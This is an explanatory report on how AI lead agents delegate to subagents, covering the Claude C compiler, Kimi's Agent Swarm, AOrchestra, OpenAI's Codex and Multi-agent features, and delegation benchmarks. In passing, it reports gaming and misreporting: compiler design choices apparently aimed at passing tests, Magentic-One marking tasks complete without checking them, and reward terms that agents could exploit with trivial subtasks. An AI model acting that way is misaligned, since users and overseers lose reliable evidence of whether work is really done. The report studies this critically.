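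Carlini worked mostly on the tests and the surrounding software. Agents work towards whatever the tests measure, so a poor test would lead them to solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks. The agents also had no sense of time and could spend hours running tests, so Carlini added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so an agent could tell when it had broken something.

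The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines, can build Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for an early stage of booting Linux on one of them. The code it produces is less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but fixes frequently broke existing features.

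Lattner (2026), who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner called the compiler a milestone and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But several design choices seemed intended to pass tests, and Lattner doubted that the compiler would handle programs outside the test suite well. Carlini had already warned that it is easy to see tests pass and wrongly assume the job is done. The 99% is therefore good evidence that the agents could work towards a clear target for two weeks, but weaker evidence of how the compiler would handle other programs.

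Lattner also questioned how original the work was. Carlini called it a "clean-room" project because the agents had no internet access, but Lattner believes the model had learned from LLVM's and GCC's code and effectively translated large parts of it. Lattner doesn't consider this a fault, since human compiler writers also learn from earlier compilers.

Both projects used models that are now well behind the best available, so the quality of the code is a poor guide to what such runs can produce in late 2026.

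### Training a lead agent to delegate

Cursor and Carlini guided their agents through prompts, roles and tests, whereas the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model to delegate. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes Agent Swarm, in which a lead agent creates subagents to suit each request and runs them in parallel.

Moonshot trained only the lead agent, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The subagents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model. Moonshot kept them frozen because the final answer is a poor guide to how each subagent performed. A subagent can do its part well or badly whether the final answer is right or wrong. Freezing the subagents let training concentrate on how the lead agent used them.

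The score for each attempt had three parts:

score = *λ*₁ × (reward for starting subagents) + *λ*₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The first part of the reward addresses what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the lead agent learns to do everything itself without finding out whether delegation would help. On its own, this part would encourage the lead agent to start subagents for no reason, so the second part rewards finished subtasks. For example, if a lead agent looking up the founding years of 60 companies starts 50 subagents without giving them workable tasks, it gains on the first part but loses on the second.

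A lead agent could still score well on both parts by giving its subagents trivial tasks. Moonshot therefore gradually reduced *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result counted.

Moonshot also limited the length of each attempt, using a measure it calls critical steps. Each time the lead agent starts a group of subagents, the measure adds the lead agent's steps to those of the slowest subagent. Looking up 60 companies at one step each takes a single agent 60 steps. If six subagents look up ten companies each, the count is 12: 1 step to delegate, 10 to search and 1 to write the answer. If one subagent gets 35 companies and the other five get 5 each, the count rises to 37.

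The limit therefore favours dividing the work evenly, which saves time, but it does little to control cost. If the lead agent assigned every company to two subagents, the searches would cost twice as much, but the count would still be 12.

Moonshot chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources or reading very long documents. The prompts contained no instructions for the lead agent to delegate.

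### Agent Swarm's limits and results

Kimi K2.5 can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, according to Moonshot's launch post, so a run with all 100 subagents could average at most 15 calls per subagent. Moonshot set separate limits for its tests. On BrowseComp, for example, the lead agent could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100. The next version, K2.6, can use up to 300 subagents, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026).

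On BrowseComp, K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% with Agent Swarm. But *Kimi K2.5* also reports 74.9% for a single agent that discarded its history when its context grew too long. This suggests that most of the 17.8-point gain came from keeping the context manageable, which doesn't require subagents.

In WideSearch, agents collect many separate items and lose points for missing items or including wrong ones. Agent Swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%. The gain was larger on Moonshot's own test, from 41.6% to 58.3%, but Moonshot had designed those tasks to reward parallel work.

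The clearest benefit was speed. Agent Swarm reached a given WideSearch score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and the advantage grew as the target score rose. These comparisons cover accuracy and time but not total tokens, so they don't show how much more the faster answers cost.

They also compare a trained lead agent with a single agent, rather than with an untrained lead agent, so they can't isolate the effect of training. In *MAS-Orchestra* (2026), the trained lead agent learned to match the structure of a task, for example by creating more subagents for more complex tasks, but this did not always improve on a single agent's results.

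The survey found no method that explicitly trained a lead agent to decide when to stop. A reward for correct answers trains this decision indirectly, since an agent that stops too early will often be wrong, but the reward only works when someone can score the result.

### Acting, delegating and finishing

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe the lead agent's choices mathematically. At each step, it can act directly, for example by running a command. It can also delegate a subtask, or finish and give an answer. Its aim is to maximise the expected value of

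(1 if it achieves the user's goal, otherwise 0) − *λ* × cost

The resource being penalized can be money, tokens, tool calls or time, and *λ* sets how heavily its use counts against success. Suppose *λ* is 0.1 per dollar and the lead agent estimates that its current answer has a 70% chance of being right. Another subagent would cost $0.60 and raise that chance to 75%. The gain is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.06, so the lead agent should finish. If *λ* were 0.05, the penalty would be 0.03, so the lead agent should delegate.

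The formula treats spending and stopping as one decision, but to use it, an agent has to estimate the chance of success. Agents often estimate this badly, as when Magentic-One marked tasks complete without checking them. Someone also has to define success, which is harder for an open-ended goal such as "build a web browser" than for a test question.

The lead agent in Ruan and colleagues' AOrchestra system can only delegate or finish. For each subtask, it chooses the subagent's instructions, background information, tools and model. In the experiments, it could make up to 10 attempts, and each subagent could take up to 50 steps. The resulting maximum of 500 subagent steps matched the limit for the rival systems.

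With Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra correctly answered 80.0% of GAIA's validation questions at an average cost of $0.79 per question. A simple single agent on the same model correctly answered 49.1% at $0.07 per question. By the formula, the extra spending is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than about $2.33. But on a set of software repair tasks, AOrchestra scored 76% with DeepSeek-V3.2 subagents, while a simple coding agent on DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 84%.

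Ruan and colleagues also tested how much a subagent should know, which Claude Code users decide when they choose between a fresh subagent and a fork. Subagents that received only an instruction answered 86% of 50 GAIA questions correctly, those that inherited the lead agent's whole history answered 84%, and those that received background selected by the lead agent answered 96%. The difference is only five or six questions, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the view that both missing information and clutter cause errors.

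Two methods of improving the lead agent had opposite effects on cost. The first trained a small model on 2,000 examples of a stronger model delegating, without trying to reduce cost. The model's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 68.5%, but its cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68, partly because it made more attempts. In the second, another model repeatedly revised the lead agent's prompt to improve both accuracy and cost, based on measurements of each. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.2%, and cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57.

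### Who holds an open-ended goal

In all four cases, the goal came from outside the agents, but the cases differed in who turned it into tasks and what could end the run.

| Case | Who wrote the goal | Who created the subtasks | What could end the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor's browser | Lin | Planners | The judge in the January design; in the later one, the planners finishing or a person |
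| C compiler | Carlini, who also supplied the tests | Each agent, mostly from failing tests | A person, since the script restarted agents forever |
| Kimi's Agent Swarm | The user, or the test | The trained lead agent | The lead agent's answer or a step limit |
| AOrchestra | The test | The lead agent | The lead agent's decision to finish, or 10 attempts |

The compiler's agents had instructions to keep going until the work was perfect, and none had the authority to end the project. One accidentally stopped its own loop with a command that shut down the program running it.

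On one reading, an open-ended goal remains the user's throughout, and the planner only works out how to achieve it. Lin's experience supports this. Given vague instructions to implement web standards, the agents spent time on obscure features. They also used outside libraries for parts they could have written themselves, until Lin banned specific libraries. Lin concluded that agents follow instructions to the end, "good or bad". Carlini could likewise redirect the compiler's agents by changing the tests.

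The other reading is that a planner that keeps creating its own tasks holds the goal in practice. An instruction to build a browser leaves thousands of questions for someone to answer. In Lin's final design, the root planner "owns the entire scope of the user's instructions", while workers have no information about the larger project. Lin also told Willison that a run can be stopped but not steered once it has started. During the project, the agents decided to turn JavaScript off while they worked on other parts. One added an existing JavaScript engine rather than wait for the agents building a new one.

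The choice of model also affected when the work ended. Lin found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop earlier and take more shortcuts than GPT-5.2, which suggests that the instruction alone doesn't determine when a model treats the work as finished.

A defender of the first reading could reply that human employees also make decisions their instructions don't cover, and the project doesn't become theirs. That is a fair point about authority, since Lin could reject the agents' choices and did so when a later run removed one of the libraries they had picked. But an employer can usually step in during the work, whereas Lin could only stop the run or, after paying for the work, write better instructions for the next one.

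So the first reading seems right about who has authority over the goal, and the second about who decides what the goal means during a run. How much the planner decides depends on how much the instructions and tests leave open, and on how long it works before a person can revise them. Carlini's tests settled more in advance than Lin's instructions did, although the agents building the compiler still had to decide how to treat programs that no test covered. Terzian's proposal for regular human review would shorten the time between revisions. If Lin could have reordered the planner's tasks every evening, the decision to leave JavaScript off could have lasted a day instead of the rest of the run.

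## Subagents in OpenAI's Codex and Responses API, 2026

OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex, its coding agent, in mid-March 2026, and Willison (2026) found them very similar to Claude Code's. But Claude Code's lead agent could delegate whenever a task matched a subagent's description, while Codex delegated only when the user asked. That summer, OpenAI added a setting that lets the model delegate without being asked. It also began offering developers a hosted version with no fixed limit on how many subagents a run can create.

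### Delegation on request

According to OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, Codex didn't start subagents automatically. The user had to write something like "spawn two agents" or "use one agent per point". OpenAI advised users to say how to divide the work, whether Codex should wait for every subagent, and what each one should send back. In Anthropic's Research system, the lead agent made the plan and wrote those instructions.

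In one of OpenAI's examples, a programmer asks for a review of code changes on six points, including security, bugs and unreliable tests, with one subagent per point. Codex waits for all six subagents and returns a combined summary. The six subagents fit the default limit of six open threads, where a thread is one agent's conversation.

The default depth limit was one layer, so the six reviewers couldn't start subagents. OpenAI advised most users to keep that limit, because with a higher one, a broad instruction to delegate could lead to repeated rounds of delegation. With a limit of two layers, for example, the security reviewer might split security into six more points and delegate those too. Both defaults still appeared in OpenAI's documentation in mid-June.

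### One worker per spreadsheet row

The May documentation also describes an experimental tool, `spawn_agents_on_csv`, for large numbers of similar jobs. The user supplies a CSV spreadsheet and an instruction with placeholders, such as "Review {path} owned by {owner}". For each row, Codex fills in the placeholders and starts one subagent, called a worker. After the batch finishes, Codex writes the results to another spreadsheet.

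Each worker must submit its result exactly once, through a dedicated tool. If it exits without submitting a result, Codex marks the row with an error. A user who submits 60 rows can therefore see which ones still need a review, whereas a written summary might leave out a failed review.

The user can also require each result to have certain fields, such as a risk rating and a short explanation. This makes the results easy to sort but doesn't make the ratings consistent. Since each worker works on its own row, one might rate a missing check as high risk and another the same fault as medium.

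By default, a worker times out after 1,800 seconds (30 minutes). If six workers run at a time and each uses its full 30 minutes, 60 rows take five hours. The user can change the timeout, but it doesn't limit tokens, and a worker could use a great many in 30 minutes. But the number of rows fixes the number of workers before the run starts, as long as the depth limit stays at one.

By September, OpenAI's main page on subagents no longer described the batch tool.

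### When delegation without a request arrived

On 22 June 2026, version 0.142.0 of Codex's command-line program turned the delegation rule into a setting (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*). One mode kept the old rule, and a new "proactive" mode let Codex start subagents when it judged them useful.

Four days later, OpenAI announced an "ultra" mode for its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that used subagents to speed up complex work. OpenAI at first limited access to a small group of partners (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The general release followed on 9 July. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), ultra coordinates four agents in parallel by default and uses more tokens to get faster and better results on demanding tasks.

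Codex users needed a Plus plan or higher to use it. OpenAI also offered it to Pro and Enterprise users of ChatGPT Work, an agent launched the same day that can gather information from a user's connected apps (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). Delegation without a request therefore became available to most people on 9 July, though Codex users could have encountered the proactive mode a little earlier.

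OpenAI's documentation from September describes Ultra as an effort level that the user selects. It combines the most intensive reasoning with permission to delegate when parallel agents would significantly improve speed or quality. At most other levels in ChatGPT Work, the user has to ask for subagents.

The rule is slightly looser when Codex runs on a user's own computer. There, Codex also delegates if a skill (a reusable set of instructions for one kind of task) or the project's AGENTS.md file calls for it. AGENTS.md holds standing instructions for agents, much like Claude Code's CLAUDE.md. In June, Vaughan wrote that AGENTS.md could not override the need for a request, so either OpenAI changed the rule over the summer or Vaughan was mistaken. If one person adds "have a subagent review every change" to the file, Codex now delegates those reviews for everyone on the project, including people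 who have never read the file.

### The rule is a prompt

In *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, Vaughan (2026) quotes the instructions Codex gives the model in each mode. In the stricter mode, Codex tells the model not to start subagents unless the user explicitly asks for them. In proactive mode, it tells the model that any earlier instruction requiring such a request no longer applies.

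The model therefore has to decide whether an ambiguous instruction like "check this from every angle" counts as a request for subagents, as "use three agents" clearly does. Codex users who want to be certain that no subagents start can switch off the multi-agent tools.

Subagents may also inherit Ultra's freedom to delegate. According to the September documentation, a subagent uses its parent's model and effort level unless the user sets them differently. In a thread called *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a user on OpenAI's forum posted settings to prevent this. The settings give subagents the "max" effort level instead of "ultra", allow only two at a time, and include an instruction that subagents must not start others unless the user asks.

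In May, the software's default depth limit stopped subagents from delegating further. The September page no longer lists a depth limit, so this user relied on a prompt instead. One post isn't enough to establish how often Ultra's subagents delegate further, but the concern follows from the documented inheritance rule.

### A token budget shared by all the agents

Vaughan also describes a June bug report from a user whose parallel reviews used up a weekly allowance 20 to 50 times faster than normal. The user counted 248 sessions over two days and 632 log entries within one second. There were more log entries than sessions, so each entry can't have been a separate subagent. Vaughan blames the proactive mode, though a single bug report is weak evidence of how much of the allowance that mode usually uses.

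That month, OpenAI's developers were adding a token budget to Codex that the lead agent and all its subagents share. *Abort turns when rollout budgets expire* (rka-oai, 2026), a code change, describes a single ledger in which every agent records its token use. Once the budget runs out, each agent stops the next time it records any use. Agents can finish the response they are writing, so the total can exceed the limit. In Vaughan's example, ten agents writing 2,000-token responses could exceed the budget by about 20,000 tokens.

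When the budget runs out, the lead agent stops too, so if five subagents use the last of it, the user may have paid for five reports that no agent is left to combine. Codex tries to prevent this by periodically showing the agents how many tokens remain, so that they can finish in time. The user gets less information than the agents, because as of September, according to Vaughan, Codex had no command for checking the balance.

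The charge for each response is

charge = *w*₁ × (tokens written) + *w*₂ × (tokens read)

The user can set the weights for tokens read and tokens written. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file from September, gives 1 as the default for each, while Vaughan gives 0.1 for tokens read. Suppose a subagent reads 40,000 tokens and writes 2,000 in one response. This counts as 42,000 tokens with OpenAI's weights and 6,000 with Vaughan's, so a budget of 500,000 would fully cover 11 such responses with OpenAI's weights and 83 with Vaughan's. It is therefore safer to set the weights than to rely on the defaults.

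OpenAI's sample file describes the budget as under development and off by default, so someone who only selected Ultra in September didn't have its protection.

### Multi-agent in the Responses API

Developers can add similar delegation to their own software with Multi-agent, a feature of the Responses API, which lets programs send requests to OpenAI's models. Multi-agent launched in beta with GPT-5.6 in July. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's ultra setting works the same way.

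The developer turns on a setting, and the lead agent, which OpenAI calls the root agent, decides which subagents to create, whereas handoffs require the developer to define specialists in advance. According to OpenAI's guide as of November 2026, OpenAI's servers run the agents and carry out the following six actions.

| Action | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| `spawn_agent` | Creates a subagent and gives it a task |
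| `send_message` | Leaves a message for an agent without starting new work |
| `followup_task` | Gives an existing subagent more work and starts it again if necessary |
| `wait_agent` | Waits for an update from another agent |
| `interrupt_agent` | Interrupts an agent's current work but keeps its context |
| `list_agents` | Lists the agents, their status and the last task each received |

Each agent's name shows which agent started it. The root agent is `/root`, a reviewer it starts might be `/root/reviewer`, and a tester started by that reviewer would be `/root/reviewer/tester`. Developers can use the names in the logs to trace a subagent to the agent that created it. The `followup_task` action doesn't work on the root agent, so a subagent can send the root a message but can't assign it work.

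By default, up to three subagents can be active at once across the whole tree. Including the root agent, that makes four agents, the same as Ultra's default. If three reviewers are active, for example, none of them can have a tester running as well. The developer can raise this limit as high as they like. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the number of layers or the total number of subagents.

All subagents use the model and tools specified in the request. A developer therefore can't use a cheaper model for routine searches within the same run, as Claude Code users can, or give one subagent fewer tools than another. If the request includes a tool for changing a customer database, even a subagent that only needs to read the database gets that tool.

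An agent that creates a subagent can choose how much of its conversation to pass on. One example in OpenAI's guide passes on all of it, as a fork does in Claude Code. The forum user's instructions recommend passing on none by default.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI advises against using several agents when the parts of a task depend heavily on each other. It also advises against Multi-agent when the work must follow a fixed sequence, because the model may divide the same request differently on another run.

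### The injected instructions

Every Multi-agent run includes instructions from OpenAI that the developer can't edit or remove. The root agent's instructions describe it as the primary agent in a team working to fulfil "the user's goals". A subagent's instructions describe a team working "to complete a task" and don't mention the user. Subagents can learn about the user's aims if the root agent includes them in the task or passes on the conversation.

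Both versions describe all the agents as "equally intelligent and capable", with the same tools. They explain how to create subagents, send messages and assign more work, and how many agents can be active at once. They also tell each subagent that it can start its own subagents, and that its final response will go straight to the agent that started it.

The instructions contain little about how to use these powers. They don't explain when a subagent is worth using, what to do when two subagents give conflicting answers, or when to stop creating more. Anthropic's 2025 Research prompt included rules on when to use subagents and when to stop creating them, such as using one subagent for a simple fact.

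A developer can add such rules in a separate message. OpenAI offers two examples that closely match the two modes in Codex. One forbids subagents unless the user asks for them, and the other tells the model to use them "when parallel work would materially improve speed or quality". A developer can therefore make the same software follow either the Codex rule of May or the Ultra rule by changing a sentence or two. The builder's guide describes the model as easy to steer this way, but claims only that instructions make the model more likely to delegate when the extra tokens are worthwhile.

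### A code review by three subagents

One of OpenAI's example requests asks for three agents to review code changes for correctness, security and missing tests. It also asks for the root agent to reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings and return a prioritized list.

Suppose the online bookshop has added gift vouchers to its checkout page, and the page locks customers out after three wrong codes. The root agent creates the three reviewers and waits. The correctness reviewer reports that honest customers will mistype long codes and recommends removing the lock. The security reviewer recommends keeping it, because otherwise a thief could guess until a code worked. The third reviewer reports that no test covers the lock.

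The root agent has to reconcile these findings because the developer asked it to. It might use `followup_task` to ask the security reviewer whether a limit of ten attempts would be safe, or it might settle the question itself. The injected instructions don't favour either reviewer's opinion. If the root agent recommends ten attempts and a new test, the programmer won't learn that the reviewers disagreed unless the final answer mentions it, because OpenAI's sample code extracts only that answer. Leaving out the disagreement would be unfortunate, since the bookshop might have its own view on how much fraud to risk for convenience.

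Over an ordinary HTTP connection, the response ends when every active agent has either finished or paused for the developer's application to run a function. The bookshop's code changes are in the request, so the reviewers may not need any functions. If they don't, the response ends only when all four agents have finished, even if the root agent writes its answer while the test reviewer is still working.

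A review can take several requests if a reviewer needs something from the application. For example, the security reviewer might call a function to fetch the login code and then pause. Once the other agents have finished or paused, the response ends without a completed review. The application runs the function and sends the result in a new request, and the reviewer continues.

This can stall if the root agent is waiting for the reviewer. The root agent can't continue until the reviewer reports, the reviewer can't report without the login code, and the application can't send the code until the response ends. One of OpenAI's sample programs avoids this by instructing the root agent to finish without waiting and compare the findings in a later request. OpenAI recommends a WebSocket connection for work with many function calls, because it stays open and lets the application send each result while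 the other agents keep working.

### What limits total spending

Developers can normally cap the number of tool calls in the Responses API with `max_tool_calls`, but Multi-agent doesn't support this setting. OpenAI's guide also doesn't describe a token budget for the whole tree of agents. Developers can still control a run in several other ways.

| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open |
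| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on active subagents | How many work at the same time | How many run in total |
| Instructions on delegation | When the model should use subagents | Whether the model follows them correctly |
| Refusing function calls in the application | Use of the developer's own functions | Web searches and other tools that OpenAI runs |
| Time limit in the application | How long the application waits | Tokens used before the time is up |

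The managed Agents API, which runs the Codex agent loop on OpenAI's servers, also has settings to turn on subagents and limit how many are active (OpenAI).

If three subagents run at a time and each takes two minutes, the root agent can run 90 in an hour. At 50 cents each, that would cost $45 an hour, plus the cost of the root agent's tokens. A limit of one subagent at a time would reduce this to 30 subagents and $15 an hour, but the run could still go on indefinitely.

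Multi-agent enables automatic compaction and applies it separately to the root agent and each subagent, so each can keep working after its conversation outgrows the context window. This helps with large jobs, but it also removes a limit that might have stopped a wasteful one.

If the model keeps creating subagents, the run continues until the model ends it or something outside the model intervenes. Three of OpenAI's sample programs stop waiting after four minutes, a sensible precaution for a short review. A developer whose agents rely on the application's own functions can also count the calls and refuse any beyond a set number. The agents could still keep reasoning and creating subagents after a refusal, so the application would also need to stop sending new requests or close the connection.

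## Tests of whether delegation helps, June 2025 to November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic advise against splitting a task whose parts depend heavily on each other. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, went further in June 2025, when its co-founder Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that teams of agents working together were too fragile for serious products. Anthropic explained the design of its Research system the next day.

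### The Flappy Bird example

Yan's example is a request to copy Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One subagent gets the moving background and the other gets the bird. The first misunderstands its task and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like game art and moves nothing like the original. The lead agent then has to combine the two mismatched parts.

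Sending both subagents the original request might not fix this. In real use, the user has often sent several messages, and the lead agent may have read files before deciding how to split the work. Any detail in those messages or files could change what a subtask means. Yan's first principle is therefore that agents should share the full record of their work, which is roughly what a fork in Claude Code now receives.

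Even with the full record, subagents that work at the same time can't see each other's choices. In Yan's second version, both subagents interpret the task correctly, but the bird and the background come out in different visual styles because nobody specified a style and each subagent picked its own. Yan's second principle is that actions carry unstated decisions and conflicting decisions produce bad results.

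A lead agent could avoid this clash by naming a style in both delegation messages. But it can only settle the decisions it anticipates, and a program involves many small ones, such as how to handle an empty input.

In a post that contains no measurements, Yan recommended a single agent that works through the task in order, with a second model to compress the history of very long jobs. This gives up the time saved by parallel work, and Yan admitted that the compression is hard to get right. Yan did not object to subagents that only answer a well-defined question, which was how Claude Code mostly used them at the time.

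### What Cognition said and shipped afterwards

Cognition had already announced its own team of agents, MultiDevin, in September 2024. In MultiDevin, one manager assigned work to up to ten workers. It was for large backlogs of tasks, which are less likely to conflict than the parts of one game.

Yan was still arguing for single agents in September 2025, according to jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). Six months later, Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) announced that a main Devin could split a large task among several others. These work in parallel, each on its own virtual machine, and test their changes before reporting back to the main Devin, which resolves any conflicts.

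In *Multi-Agents* (April 2026), Yan still thought that agents writing in parallel rarely worked well, but reported success with teams in which one agent writes and the others advise.

One such adviser reviews Devin's code changes. It finds an average of two bugs per set of changes, about 58% of them severe. Surprisingly, given Yan's first principle, it works best when it knows nothing about the coding agent's work beforehand. Yan says this is because a short context helps the model notice subtle problems, and because a reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions can question bad ones. The coding agent, which does have the instructions, then decides which findings to act on. The figures don't show how many of these bugs the coding agent would have found by rereading its own work.

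A cheaper model can also consult a stronger one. When Cognition paired its SWE-1.5 model with Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-1.5 was poor at detecting when it needed help and choosing which questions to send. Pairing Claude with a GPT model worked better because the agents could send each problem to whichever model was better at it.

The managed Devins fit the one-writer rule less well, since each can change code. Yan writes that manager agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and wrongly assumed that the other agents shared their knowledge. Agents also didn't pass on discoveries that affected the rest of the team. Cognition addressed each problem separately and was still working on all of them in April.

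Yan found the large public demonstrations exciting, including Cursor's browser and Anthropic's C compiler, but pointed out that those projects had simple tests of success, which most software lacks. That difference also limits what benchmarks can show, since a benchmark needs a way to score the result.

### One agent with the same resources

Anthropic's 90.2% gain came from a comparison that didn't equalise token use, and Moonshot's results for Agent Swarm didn't either. Later studies tried to control for this difference.

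Google's *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It standardised the tools, prompts and computing power, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, a centrally coordinated team, a team of peers, and a hybrid of the last two.

Teams helped when their coordination suited the structure of the task and made results worse when it didn't. Splitting up work is more suitable when the parts are independent, like the bakery's three searches, than when steps build on each other, so an average over both kinds of task would be a poor guide to either. Stronger models raised the average score under all five arrangements, so a better model can help with or without a team.

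*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models lead a team on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. The tasks include understanding a collection of documents averaging over 200,000 tokens, writing a long survey article, and filling in a table from web searches. The lead agent can't use tools or answer by itself, so it has to create subagents and choose one of six cheaper models for each.

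Most published scores aren't a fair comparison with a single agent. For example, GPT-5.4 leading a team averaged 50.5 points, against 24.4 for GPT-5-mini working alone, but GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model.

The budget test is more useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 did four of the tasks both as the leader of a team and alone. In the budget test, the single agent kept reasoning and revising its answer until it had spent as much as the team did on average. The team still did better on three of the four tasks. On long articles, Haiku scored 26.19 alone, 31.25 alone with the larger budget, and 40.50 as leader of a team. The extra money therefore accounts for about a third of the team's advantage. The rest is unlikely to be chance, because the team's score varied by only about 1.2 points between repeated runs.

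The fourth task, finding the cause of a software failure, says little because the team scored only 2 points out of 100.

The test still favours the team in two ways. Haiku could give subtasks to five other models, so some of the gain may come from mixing models. On the web search task, GPT-5-mini alone scored 6.32, while a vote among all six models scored 26.66. Repeatedly revising one answer may also be a poor use of money. GPT-5-mini reached 17.69 on the same task by making several attempts and selecting the best. Gao and colleagues didn't present these as equal-budget comparisons, however.

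A language model that graded the process generally scored the lead agents lowest on merging their subagents' results. Kimi K2.5 had the most subagents working at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time, which Gao and colleagues attribute to less waiting and less repeated work.

### An engineering problem with required subagents

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a stricter test of current models, appeared in November 2026. It gave agents 12 hours and four GPUs (the processors that run AI models) to build software that serves a large language model to users. The test replays recorded requests and credits the software with simulated income for each request it completes.

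Zhou and colleagues first allowed both agents to use subagents, but neither started any. GPT-6.1 Sol, running in Codex, repeatedly generated reminders not to use them unless someone asked, which matches the older delegation rule in Codex's prompt. The researchers then required at least five subagent tasks. The table compares those runs with runs by a single agent and with SGLang, an established serving system built by people.

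| Run | Income per GPU-hour | Cost of the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 alone, high effort | $7.31 | $55.83 |
| Opus 5.5 with subagents, high effort | $10.32 | $101.63 |
| Opus 5.5 alone, medium effort | $11.07 | $90.77 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone, maximum effort | $9.70 | $42.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with subagents, maximum effort | $2.09 | $69.86 |
| SGLang | $8.18 | not applicable |

The run logs show why GPT-6.1 Sol did so much worse with subagents. Working alone, it took less than an hour to replace the slow starting software with an engine that split each layer of the model across all four GPUs. With subagents, it kept the original model code and assigned different layers to different GPUs. The typical request took 34 seconds, compared with about 8 when it worked alone, and the server completed 209 requests, compared with 816.

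GPT-6.1 Sol had divided the work into 18 small jobs, such as improving one GPU routine or adjusting one setting. These produced patches to the existing design, whereas its earlier success had come from replacing that design. One subagent considered a replacement and warned that it would be "a new execution/cache/loader stack, not a safe flag change". The warning about the amount of work was reasonable, but the lead agent took it as a reason not to try, although finding the best design was still the lead agent's task and the subagent had a much narrower job.

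The lead agent also reserved the GPUs for itself, so its subagents mostly couldn't test their work on the hardware. It used about 28% of its tool calls for coordination and completed 8 full-length tests, compared with 21 when it worked alone. The subagents accounted for about two-thirds of the cost, but much of what they produced, including 81 files of notes, was not included in the finished server.

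Opus 5.5 started only six subagents. Those working on GPU routines or benchmarks each got a GPU with a memory limit, so they could test what they wrote. Opus 5.5 didn't let most of them start the server or stop other processes, which kept the main system under its control. In effect, it followed Yan's advice to have one writer. But GPT-6.1 Sol also kept control of the server, so having one writer wasn't enough.

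Zhou and colleagues conclude that the result depends on how the lead agent divides the work. The logs support this, but each row in the table is a single run, and results also varied widely without subagents. GPT-6.1 Sol earned between $1.55 and $6.29 when it worked alone at lower effort levels, and $2.09 falls within that range.

The improvement for Opus 5.5 is also less impressive because its medium-effort run earned more without subagents and cost less. The high-effort agent working alone stopped after 7.2 of its 12 hours, while the medium-effort agent worked for 9.4. In the runs below maximum effort, Opus 5.5 earned more the longer it worked, so a developer might have gained as much by getting the single agent to keep working.

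### When models choose to delegate

Zhou and colleagues forced the agents to delegate, whereas *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let eight models decide whether to do so. Its 166 tasks imitate office work, such as managing a course or preparing a research survey, and require many specialised tools. The researchers judged in advance that 89 tasks called for subagents and that a single agent could handle the other 77 efficiently. They ran every task with and without the option to delegate, using the same basic tools.

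The table shows how often five of the models failed to delegate when they should have and how often they delegated unnecessarily. The last column, derived from the study's performance index, compares each model's success rate on tasks where it used subagents with its success rate on the same tasks when working alone.

| Model | Missed delegation | Unnecessary delegation | Relative change in success rate |
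| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | −26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | −15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | +3% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | +29% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | −25% |

Most of the open models did better with subagents available, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse. Over all 166 tasks, Qwen3.8-Max solved 10.2 percentage points more and cost $1.00 more per task. Kimi K3 gained the same amount and cost $0.40 less. GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer tasks and cost $4.20 more per task.

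Kimi K3 missed half of its opportunities to delegate yet gained the most, so these differences don't simply reflect how well each model judges when to delegate. It may have gained the most because it delegated mainly where the benefit was clear.

Small changes to the setup also had large effects. With general-purpose subagents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 52.8% of its opportunities to delegate and delegated unnecessarily in 9.0% of the tasks that didn't need it. When Ding and colleagues replaced those subagents with specialists, such as a financial analyst and a report writer, missed delegation fell to 16.8% but unnecessary delegation rose to 57.1%. When they kept the general-purpose subagents but required the agent to plan first, missed delegation fell to 15.7% and unnecessary delegation rose to 61.0%.

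The researchers also gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash their own plan for each task, including which subagents to use and when. It followed the plan almost perfectly, but its success rate was about the same as when it worked alone. On tasks it completed with subagents, it needed about 13% fewer sequential steps and cost about 3.2 times as much.

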